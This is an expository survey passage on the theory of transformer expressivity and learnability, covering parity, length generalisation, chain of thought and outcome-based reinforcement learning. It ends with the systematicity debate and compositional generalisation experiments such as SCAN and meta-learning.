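| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| On the order of log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| On the order of n | At most what a computer can do in time n² |
| Up to a polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
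| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. To imitate one, the transformer writes one token per step, recording the machine's new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. It finds the head's current position by adding up the recorded moves. It then finds the last step at which the head was in the same place and reads the symbol written there. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is Turing-complete, which means it can run any program.

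A fair criticism of the early proofs is that most used average-hard attention and numbers of growing precision, and no one builds models like that. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) showed that T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, even at fixed precision. But according to Brösamle and Eckstein, that construction has to encode positions differently for each problem.

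Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, gave the first such proof for transformers with softmax attention. The transformer in their proof simulates machines that keep a few counters, because softmax attention is good at computing the proportion of earlier tokens of some kind but has more trouble locating one exact position. To handle every kind of input, the transformer also needs information about how far apart two tokens are. The number of tokens it writes can grow exponentially with the running time of the original machine.

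Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this slowdown. Their transformers use softmax attention with rounded numbers, and the number of tokens grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. But the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the time limit, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles each. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

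They also analysed a variant in which the model periodically writes a summary, discards the earlier text and continues from the summary. The required network size then depends on how much memory the computation needs, which can be far less than the time it takes. To test the theory on trained models, they taught small transformers to solve Sudoku by systematic trial and error. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the full text failed once it passed a certain length. Making these models larger improved their results, as the new theory predicts, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the remedy suggested by the older theory, made almost no difference.

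Small changes in the assumptions can reverse such a conclusion. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied the original transformer design, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. They assumed fixed precision and gave the network no information about word order. Such a transformer can check whether a text contains exactly five copies of a token, but not whether one token is more common than another. If its output never ends, it eventually repeats in a loop. Writing out intermediate steps does not help it much, so the claim that transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete is true only of designs that can keep track of token positions.

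### Which "transformers cannot" claims survive

Any transformer with two or more layers can compose two facts, in the sense that some setting of its parameters would work. In a single pass, transformers probably cannot carry out long sequential computations on inputs that are long compared with the number of layers. A model that writes its steps down, as reasoning models do, can carry them out if it writes enough steps. Writing only ten lines of working gives a model little help in following a thousand swaps.

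Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven such theories, including AC0 and TC0, with what trained networks did on a common set of tasks. No theory matched all the results. Predictions that a task is hard were correct much more often than predictions that it is easy. One explanation is that many "easy" predictions rely on parameters that a mathematician set by hand. A prediction of failure can also be correct for the wrong reason. Some networks failed to fit even their training data, which points to a problem with training rather than expressivity. Some "hard" predictions were wrong. One theory, which models attention as a plain average over earlier tokens, predicts that following a chain of references through a text is hard, but small transformers learned to do it, even on texts longer than those they had trained on.

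People face similar limits when they work without paper. Someone who hears the swaps one at a time can keep the current order in mind and update it, as a recurrent network does. If fifty swaps appear on a screen together and the person must answer immediately, almost anyone will fail. Psychologists commonly estimate that people can hold about four unrelated items in mind, and few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, even though they know the method.

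The comparison also holds in theory. A brain has a finite number of states, so a person with no external memory cannot check whether a string of unlimited length reads the same backwards, though a short computer program can. Few would say that such a person cannot reason. When Alan Turing described his machines in 1936, he had in mind a person with pencil and paper, and the paper corresponds to the machines' unlimited memory.

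## What a neural network can learn from examples

A function is learnable if the architecture can represent it and training finds it from a realistic amount of data. Expressivity and learnability can diverge widely, even on a task that a child can do with a pencil.

### Odd or even

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. The string 1101 contains three, so the answer is "odd".

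Every transformer with unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads a single position, fails to compute parity at some input length, because such transformers stay within AC0 and parity lies outside it. Softmax attention can instead average over the whole string. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute parity in one pass if its precision grows with the logarithm of the length.

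Two layers are enough if every position can read the whole string. Suppose the string has n digits, k of which are 1, and position i receives the number i as part of its input.

1. The first layer averages the digits, which gives k/n at every position.
2. The feedforward step at position i computes ReLU(k − i + 1) − 2 ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i − 1), with everything divided by n. The result is above zero only where i = k.
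3. The second layer averages these results over the odd positions and over the even ones. If the odd positions have the higher average, k is odd.

For 1101, only the third position gets a value above zero, and 3 is odd. The method works at any length, but the difference in step 3 shrinks roughly as 1/n², so it eventually becomes too small for a number format with a fixed number of bits to represent. Stated accurately, the common claim is that transformers with fixed precision cannot compute parity at every length.

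Training, however, rarely produces such a solution, even for short strings. Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on parity, and it failed on strings of just eight binary digits. With 65,536 training examples, its accuracy on those examples ranged from 49.7 to 59.1 per cent across five runs, where guessing gives 50. Only 256 such strings exist, so each appeared about 256 times on average, yet the network still did not memorise their parities. A table of 256 entries is easy to represent, so the obstacle must lie in the training.

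### Functions that depend on every digit

Altabaa and colleagues summarise an explanation that Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed in 2024, based on a function's average sensitivity. This is the number of digits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. For parity on n digits, it is n, because flipping any digit changes the answer. For majority, which asks whether more than half the digits are 1, flipping one digit changes the answer only when the numbers of 1s and 0s are almost equal. With 101 digits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

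When a transformer averages over a long string of n binary digits, flipping one digit moves the average by only 1/n. To compute parity, later layers must turn that tiny change into the opposite answer, which makes them just as sensitive to tiny changes in the parameters. Hahn and Rofin proved that the parameter settings that compute parity are therefore sharp, isolated points, which gradient descent is unlikely to reach. Partial progress also doesn't improve accuracy on parity, because a network that uses all but one of the digits does no better than guessing. When the task is majority, each extra digit improves the guess a little.

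An experiment with sparse parity supports this account. In this task, the answer depends on only a few fixed positions in a long string, and the training examples do not mark which ones. The network that failed on eight-digit parity learned sparse parity at every length tested, up to 256 digits.

### Programs that can only count

Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs longer than any in training. Coverage does not help here, because it assumes inputs of a fixed length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, whether they had 50 million or 3 billion parameters. Yet models trained on 30-digit sums could add 60-digit numbers.

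Researchers use RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, to predict when transformers will generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on. According to the RASP-L conjecture of 2024, they do so on exactly those tasks that have a short program in a variant called RASP-L.

C-RASP, or counting RASP, is a variant that is easier to analyse mathematically. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there, combine true-or-false values with "and", "or" and "not", and add or compare counts. It can also count the positions so far at which some statement was true, and this is its only way of carrying information from one position to another. An attention head that gives every position equal weight does much the same, since it returns the proportion of positions at which the statement holds. This program checks whether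 brackets match:

- opens = the number of "(" so far
- closes = the number of ")" so far
- bad = closes is greater than opens
- errors = the number of positions so far where bad is true
- accept if, at the last position, errors is 0 and opens equals closes

On the string "())(" it computes:

| Symbol | opens | closes | bad | errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| ) | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
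| ) | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |
| ( | 2 | 2 | no | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but `errors` is 1, so the program rejects the string. The same five lines work for strings of any length. No C-RASP program computes parity, because the language can compare counts but cannot test whether a count is odd.

In 2025 Xinting Huang and others proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes this learner in plain terms. It receives every input up to length n with the correct answer. It considers only transformers of limited precision whose use of position depends on the distance between tokens and stops beyond some distance. From those that fit all the data perfectly, it selects one that scores well on a measure of simplicity. If a C-RASP program solves the task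 and n is large enough, the selected transformer is also correct on inputs longer than n.

By contrast, ordinary training uses only a sample of the possible inputs, may never fit them perfectly, and does not explicitly select the simplest solution.

### How long the training examples must be

The theorem does not say how large n has to be. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. (The bracket program has two levels, because "errors" counts the results of comparing other counts.)

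Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm for finding a sufficient length would solve a problem known to be unsolvable. If we knew that length, we could check whether two programs always agree by running both on every input up to that length. The proof translates equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs, each of which accepts some string exactly when its equation has a solution. Comparing such a program with one that rejects every string would therefore tell us whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can determine for all such equations.

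This is a worst-case result, and many tasks may need only short examples. For transformers with fixed precision, Yang and colleagues did find a computable bound, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

Using longer training examples can help far more than adding extra ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) analysed idealised learners with fixed precision on random strings. In their bound, a string is sure to reveal the relevant behaviour if it triggers at least C changes in a model's internal state, and each letter triggers one with probability at least 1/s, where s is the size of the alphabet. If s is 2 and C is 10, a string of 10 letters has about a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering ten changes, and a string of 20 letters has a 59 per cent chance. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of examples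 required for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Lengthening the strings further brings little benefit, and adding examples then helps more. The addition experiments are consistent with this, since training on longer sums helped, while adding more data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

### Training on short chains of thought

A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle run any program, but it may not learn to do so from short examples. Two theoretical results seem to contradict each other. Kraus and colleagues conclude that transformers using chain of thought can learn to generalize to longer problems only on tasks in TC0. Jiang and colleagues proved that such transformers can learn to generalize this way on any computable yes-or-no task.

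Kraus and colleagues use essentially the same idealised learner as Jiang and colleagues. Assuming a fixed set of symbols and standard transformer position encodings, Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can produce every step of a chain of thought for some task, the task is in TC0. This excludes tracking five shuffled objects, unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Jiang and colleagues also proved that C-RASP with chain of thought cannot recognise palindromes of every length. Their positive result requires an additional, specially designed position encoding.

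In this encoding, the number of each position, written in binary, represents a set of positions in the text. For example, position 107 is 1101011 in binary. Dropping everything up to and including the first 0 leaves 1011, which marks positions 1, 3 and 4. To record where the letter "a" occurs in its input, the transformer writes filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, represents the right set. The theorem is correct, but the construction is impractical because an input of 40 letters requires more than two trillion tokens. Kraus and colleagues note that no one has yet trained a language model with such an encoding, though it helped a great deal in small experiments. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic with binary numbers at lengths up to 100. With the encoding, accuracy was 100 per cent on all five tasks at lengths up to 300. Without it, accuracy on multiplication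 was 64.4 per cent at the training lengths and 0.02 per cent at lengths from 101 to 200.

Kraus and colleagues get past the limit in another way, by letting the set of symbols grow with the problem. They attach a unique label, called a signpost, to each item, so the transformer can find the item by its label without locating a position. The chain of thought then records only changes of value. If a cell starts at 0, its current value is 1 when the record contains one more change to 1 than to 0. This again reduces the problem to counting. With signposts and a record of changes, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine.

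The format of the steps also matters for parity. Kraus and colleagues used a chain of thought that starts with "even" and adds one word for each 1 in the input, alternating between "odd" and "even". The last word is the answer. For 1101, the chain is "even, odd, even, odd". Small transformers trained on strings of up to 30 digits stayed accurate on strings of up to 60 with this format, but not with an ordinary chain of thought.

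Huang, Wen and colleagues studied gradient descent instead of an idealised learner. They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to track shuffled objects from worked examples, the first such proof for a problem believed to lie outside TC0. The trained model handles sequences only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. It can handle much longer ones on simpler tasks, such as tracking a rotating dial, because only one rotation takes the dial from a given setting to another. By contrast, 24 of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects move a given object to a given place, and these similar instructions draw the model's attention away from the relevant one. Each round of further training on the model's own solutions can double the length it handles.

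The assumptions that separate these results are:

| Result | Symbols | Position information | Learner | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus and colleagues, limit | Fixed set | Standard | Idealised | Only tasks in TC0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Fixed set | Special relative encoding | Idealised | Any computable task |
| Kraus and colleagues, signposts | Growing set | Standard | Idealised | Any computable task |
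| Huang, Wen and colleagues | Growing set | None | Gradient descent | Tracking shuffled objects |

### Seven theories compared with trained networks

Altabaa and colleagues chose seven theories and tested them on 19 tasks. The tasks include majority, parity, looking up an item in a list, binary addition, matching brackets, following chains of references and finding routes through networks. In the first of three tests, they trained small transformers on up to 65,536 examples per task and tested them on new inputs of the same length. The second test used training inputs of size 8 to 32 and test inputs of size up to 256, with 27 combinations of network size and position encoding. In the third, five pretrained language models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The table gives the number of correct predictions.

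| Theory | Central assumption | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer (16 tasks) | Pretrained (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head reads one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Fixed depth, no majority gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Fixed depth with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Attention only counts | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Positions exchange messages and compute without limit | 10 | 8 | 4 |
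| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Sensitive functions are hard to learn | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Every task is hard" | None | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The last row is a baseline calculated from the same results. TC0 and MPC did worse than this baseline on all three tests. TC0 identifies only what a transformer cannot do, so the tasks it counts as "easy" are just those it does not rule out. MPC assumes that each position can do unlimited computation between messages, which real transformers cannot. C-RASP did best of the six theories that cover every task. This partly supports the claim in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) that C-RASP very closely characterises the tasks on which transformers generalise to longer inputs. It was also the theory that wrongly predicted failure at following a reference through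 a text, because its attention cannot select positions by their content.

The bracket program had a more mixed result. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks in 27 configurations, and only one network matched brackets correctly on inputs eight times as long as the longest in training. It used no position encoding, as the program would suggest, but the other four runs with the same configuration failed.

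For pretrained models, no theory beat the baseline. When the models had to answer immediately, they could reliably do only two tasks on the longest inputs, both of which amount to spotting a single item in a list. They failed at majority and at looking up an item by its number, although small networks trained on these tasks learned them easily. What a language model learns therefore depends heavily on its training data as well as its architecture. When allowed to reason, GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved most of the tasks at the same lengths. It had trouble with binary addition and one lookup task. It also failed on brackets, probably because of the required answer format.

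### Learning steps from final answers

In the chain-of-thought results above, the learner sees worked solutions. Reasoning models also train by reinforcement learning on checked answers, without being given the steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues studied when this training produces a step-by-step method.

In one task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward if that is the chain it started on. It earns the reward whether it follows the links straight to the end or moves back and forth along the correct chain for a long time first, so the reward alone does not favour the efficient method.

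They proved that training finds the efficient method if a fixed share of the examples start close to the end of a chain. Training time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, and the learned method works from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. If every example starts far from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

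An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If the chance of a jump is 10 per cent at each step, the model avoids jumping 73 per cent of the time over three steps, but only 0.5 per cent over fifty. When the model starts far away, its final answer is therefore close to a coin toss, and the reward contains almost no information about which steps were good.

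Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9 per cent accuracy at that difficulty. Training on difficulties from 1 to 15 raised it to 96.2 per cent, and even training on difficulties from 1 to 10 raised it to 91.6 per cent. Training only on very easy problems also failed. The 52.9 per cent score is poor, but it is better than the theorem's prediction of almost no learning. The theorem also covers only a one-layer network with simplified attention, which must already have a slight preference for following links forwards. It explains how rewards can strengthen a weak ability, but not where that ability comes from.

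### From idealised learners to deployed models

Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, uses a theorem by Kraus and colleagues to argue that pure transformers cannot learn from examples to interpret sentences of arbitrary depth. His restatement omits the condition that the theorem guarantees failure only for some relation between training length and test length. A model could therefore succeed at twice the training length, or a hundred times, without contradicting the theorem. Wei also reports that recursion in natural language rarely goes deeper than five levels, so a model could handle nearly all real sentences without the unlimited ability he defines.

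Deployed models have a maximum text length. Kraus and colleagues calculate that for a limit of N tokens, N/2 signposts are enough to label every position, so a finite vocabulary can meet the requirement in practice. But nobody has shown that gradient descent will reliably learn to use the signposts.

The theory has nonetheless led to some useful advice. Kraus and colleagues gave three pretrained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, worked examples that numbered the items as markers. Accuracy on logical formulas and shuffled objects generally improved, especially for longer inputs. The models also predicted the final values of variables in code more accurately when a comment beside each line gave the old and new value.

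## Combining known parts in new ways

Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it before. Philosophers call this property systematicity. It is the basis of the best-known argument that neural networks are the wrong kind of system to explain human thought. That argument prompted many experiments on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts.

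### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s many psychologists began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach known as connectionism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the older view that thinking consists of operations on symbols. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued in effect as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
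2. A system that builds its thoughts out of symbols explains why.
3. A neural network either fails to explain this, or explains it only by implementing a symbol system.
4. So neural networks do not offer a rival theory of how the mind works.

They support premise 1 by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that.

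Premise 2 follows from how grammars work. Suppose a rule of English allows any noun phrase, then a verb such as "loves", then any noun phrase. A speaker who knows this rule can form all four sentences that use "loves" with "John" and "the girl" as the noun phrases. Similarly, a rule of inference that leads from "P and Q" to "Q" applies whatever P and Q are.

For premise 3, Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network that represents a thought as a set of active features, such as {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This works for one thought at a time, but the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally activates exactly the same features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. A separate feature for "the one who loves Mary" would distinguish them, but a network would need about as many such features as there are sentences. The features could instead have parts arranged by a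 grammar, but then the network would contain symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is possible, since a network can implement a Turing machine, but they would treat such a network as the hardware on which the symbol system runs. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain thought or stops being an alternative to the symbolic theory.

The conclusion is about theories of the human mind, so it is narrower than the claim that neural networks cannot reason. A network that implemented a symbol system would apply general rules and would meet the mechanism standard for reasoning.

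### Objections to the three premises

Human systematicity is imperfect, which counts against premise 1. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which follows the rules of English but which most listeners can't understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this difficulty to limited memory. People often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, and they easily follow other nested sentences, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built.

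That reply works for long or tangled sentences, but content also affects reasoning. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that knowledge of the world interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. Two arguments of the same form can therefore be judged differently because of the words in them. Thought seems to be only approximately systematic, and a symbolic theory needs something more to explain the exceptions.

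Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, as some of the argument's defenders concede. A symbol system can have gaps if its grammar excludes some combinations. For example, a grammar might allow only "Ann" before the verb in "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and only the other two names after it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that such a grammar is more complicated than one without gaps, so symbol systems are systematic by default. But this explanation depends on a preference for simple grammars, and a connectionist could appeal to a similar preference in how networks learn.

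Critics of premise 3 say that networks can have structured representations too. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had already tried many times to build them. The best-known example is Paul Smolensky's method for storing symbol structures in vectors. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) mentions many such models but complains that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

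Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is difficult to settle partly because meeting it requires an explanation, while most tests measure behaviour. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes the two in its title. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table that lists all four behaves perfectly, but it doesn't explain why a mind with three of the sentences should also have the fourth. Good behaviour on new combinations therefore cannot fully answer the challenge, but it is still the right measure of how far a learned function generalises beyond its examples.

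### A new verb

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran an influential test of this kind in *Generalization without systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 simple commands with sequences of actions. "Jump twice", for instance, becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on the rest, dividing the data in several ways:

| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
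|---|---|---|
| A random 80 per cent | The remaining 20 per cent | Over 99% |
| Those with up to 22 actions | Those with 24 to 48 actions | About 21% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | About 90% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | About 1% |

The networks had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump", yet they could not carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left".

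Swapping interchangeable parts does not solve the "jump" problem. "Jump" and "walk" call for different actions, so they are never interchangeable in Chang and colleagues' sense. The learner has to put the new verb into a familiar pattern and its action into the answer, which amounts to using a rule with a variable. However, "jump" appeared only alone in training, so the data were consistent with a language in which it never combines with anything. People would reject that possibility because they already know how verbs behave, but a network trained from scratch lacks that knowledge.

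At first, larger datasets and models helped only partly. *-CFQ* (2020) found that, in translating questions into database queries, new combinations stayed difficult at every training size, although more data kept reducing errors. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that when pretrained models were trained further on such a task, larger models generally did no better on new combinations, or did worse. Performance did improve with size when the examples were in the prompt, but smaller models with further training still did better.

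### Practice on small languages

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Meta-learning means training a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Each of their problems was a tiny invented language with four words for coloured discs and three for operations on neighbouring words. The network read some examples and one question as a single text. If "dax" means a red disc, "dax blicket" means three red discs and "kiki" means a blue disc, then "kiki blicket" should mean three blue discs. "Blicket" could mean something else in the next problem, so the network had to work out the rules from the examples each time rather than memorise them.

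People who took the same kind of test without special practice got about 80 per cent of the answers right, and the network did about as well. Goodale and Mascarenhas report from the study's supplementary material that GPT-4 scored 58 per cent. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples and replaced the question with 100 random ones, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

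In one case, "X surround Y" means X Y X, "X thrice" means X X X, and "X after Y" means Y followed by X. A is a colour the network has seen in combinations, and B is one it has seen only alone. The network had passed the original test with "B surround B after B thrice". On "A surround B after B thrice", where the answer is B B B A B A, its accuracy was 46 per cent, or 70 per cent if a second way of grouping the words is accepted. Shuffling the examples raised the stricter score from 46 to 64 per cent. With the examples in their original order, accuracy was 62 per cent when B was green and 16 per cent when B was yellow, a difference that no rule in the language justifies.

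The network also depended heavily on the range of rules it had practised, which all produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "thrice" to mean "repeat n times", and the network could learn this for n from 2 to 8, though less well as n grew. It failed at 9, and also at 1, where it only had to leave the word's meaning unchanged. Outside the range it could not even copy an answer printed among the examples. When they retrained the network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either, even though four is within the range.

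Nobody has tested people on these harder questions, so the comparison is incomplete, though it is hard to imagine a person who can learn "repeat eight times" but not "repeat once". The original result still stands, because the network did apply newly learned words to colours it had never seen them with. But the failures show that practice taught it a family of rules rather than a general ability to learn rules.

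### Errors over many steps

Longer calculations make composition harder because one mistake can make every later step wrong. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) represented each problem as a graph of elementary steps and measured how accuracy changed as the graph grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only about 4 per cent of the time. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit multiplications for the smaller problem and sixteen for the larger one, plus the additions.

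Compounding errors explain much of this decline. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all T steps are right with probability p^T. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 10-step calculation succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a 100-step calculation only 37 per cent. Dziri and colleagues proved, under similar assumptions, that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps.

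The formula applies to any fallible worker, including a person who knows the method, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on multiplication. The model was nearly perfect on the problem sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when its training included written steps. They concluded that the model was matching fragments of calculations it had seen.

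The formula also does not set a fixed limit, because it assumes that nobody checks the work. If a model catches and corrects nine of every ten mistakes, its error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and it completes 100 steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

### Scale and variety

More recent work clarifies when scaling helps. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that increasing the data and network size can produce correct answers on unseen combinations of tasks, provided that the training combinations represent the full range well enough. They also proved that, for a broad class of such tasks, the number of units required grows only in proportion to the number of parts. The number of combinations grows much faster; twenty parts that can each be present or absent already give more than a million.

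A greater variety of parts can help a system handle new combinations, even when the share of combinations used in training stays the same. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the unseen commands. Its success rate fell to 29 per cent with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands, about 16 instead of 60, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from reduced variety.

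It is hard to tell which combinations are new to a large language model. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoid this problem by asking models for the rule itself. They showed models sixteen strings of four letters, each paired with a four-by-four grid of symbols, and asked for a program that produces the grids. Each letter controlled four cells. A program that used this structure needed only eight short rules, while one that ignored it had to list all sixteen cases. Scores ranged from 0 for no use of the parts to 100 for full use. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row, 27 when each letter controlled a column, and less than 1 when the cells were scattered at random.

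The random version had the same number of parts and the same simple relation between letters and cells. o3-mini's programs for it were almost always correct, but they came close to listing every case. Checking only whether the outputs were correct would not have revealed this. The models are now old, and a list is a legitimate answer when there are only sixteen cases, but the result suggests that these models found parts more easily when the parts were next to each other in the text.

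Composition also requires knowing when a rule does not apply. A trench coat is a kind of coat, but a turncoat is not. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested this distinction on small open models. Gemma 2 scored 77 per cent with 2 billion parameters and 45 per cent with 9 billion. Among these small models, larger ones did not consistently do better on the paper's other two tests either.

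### Composition under reinforcement learning

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training language models on separate skills with training them on whole problems that combine those skills. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks involved updating data structures such as lists. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training rewarded only a correct final answer.

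Drills improved the separate skills but gave little or no benefit on whole problems. Training on whole problems improved both. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On these tasks, every model performed the separate skills almost perfectly, but the drilled model's accuracy on whole problems quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. The model trained on whole problems did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply. The models trained for the same number of steps, but each whole problem contained several operations, so some of the advantage may come from extra practice.

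He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let ε be the error rate on separate steps, measured on the kinds of step in the drills. The chance of failing a whole problem of T steps is then at most Cε, where C measures how much more often any situation arises in whole problems than in the drills. C is at least T, so for 30 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound is at least 30 per cent. It is higher if the drills rarely include situations that whole problems produce. In branching tasks, the model must also choose among several steps that are ready at once. Single-step drills never include that choice, so even perfect scores on them do not guarantee success on whole problems. Transfer from whole problems to single steps is easier, since a model that regularly solves whole problems must usually get the first step right.

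The model trained on whole problems kept its advantage over the original model on trees more lopsided or more balanced than those in training, and on networks with more or fewer links. It improved only modestly on tasks that needed a new skill, such as splitting points in two dimensions, or that hid the familiar problem in a story about clinic appointments. Direct training on the two-dimensional tasks helped far more. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to combine operations it already had, but not to supply missing ones.

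### The role left for symbols

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that neural networks now show the behaviour that people once took as evidence for symbols in the mind. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, and a language model can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Meta-learning has also produced networks that infer rules from a few examples. If networks without built-in symbols can do these things, people's ability to do them no longer shows that people have built-in symbols.

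They still give symbols an important role, which they explain using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. A computational account describes the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. An algorithmic account describes the steps and representations the system uses to reach its answer. They argue that grammar and logic belong in the computational account of both people and machines, while neural networks may give a better algorithmic account. They note that networks show these abilities only after training on the products of symbol systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code.

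Their argument weakens the case for symbols but does not show that the mind works without them. A network might behave systematically because it has learned to implement a symbol system, a possibility Griffiths and colleagues accept. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like systematicity. How people learn from so little data also remains unexplained. Language models train on trillions of words or pieces of words, while a person needs an estimated 10 to 100 million words, at least ten thousand times fewer. Networks trained on amounts of data closer to a child's do not yet have strong symbolic abilities, so networks resemble people much more in how they behave than in how they learn.

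### Data or architecture

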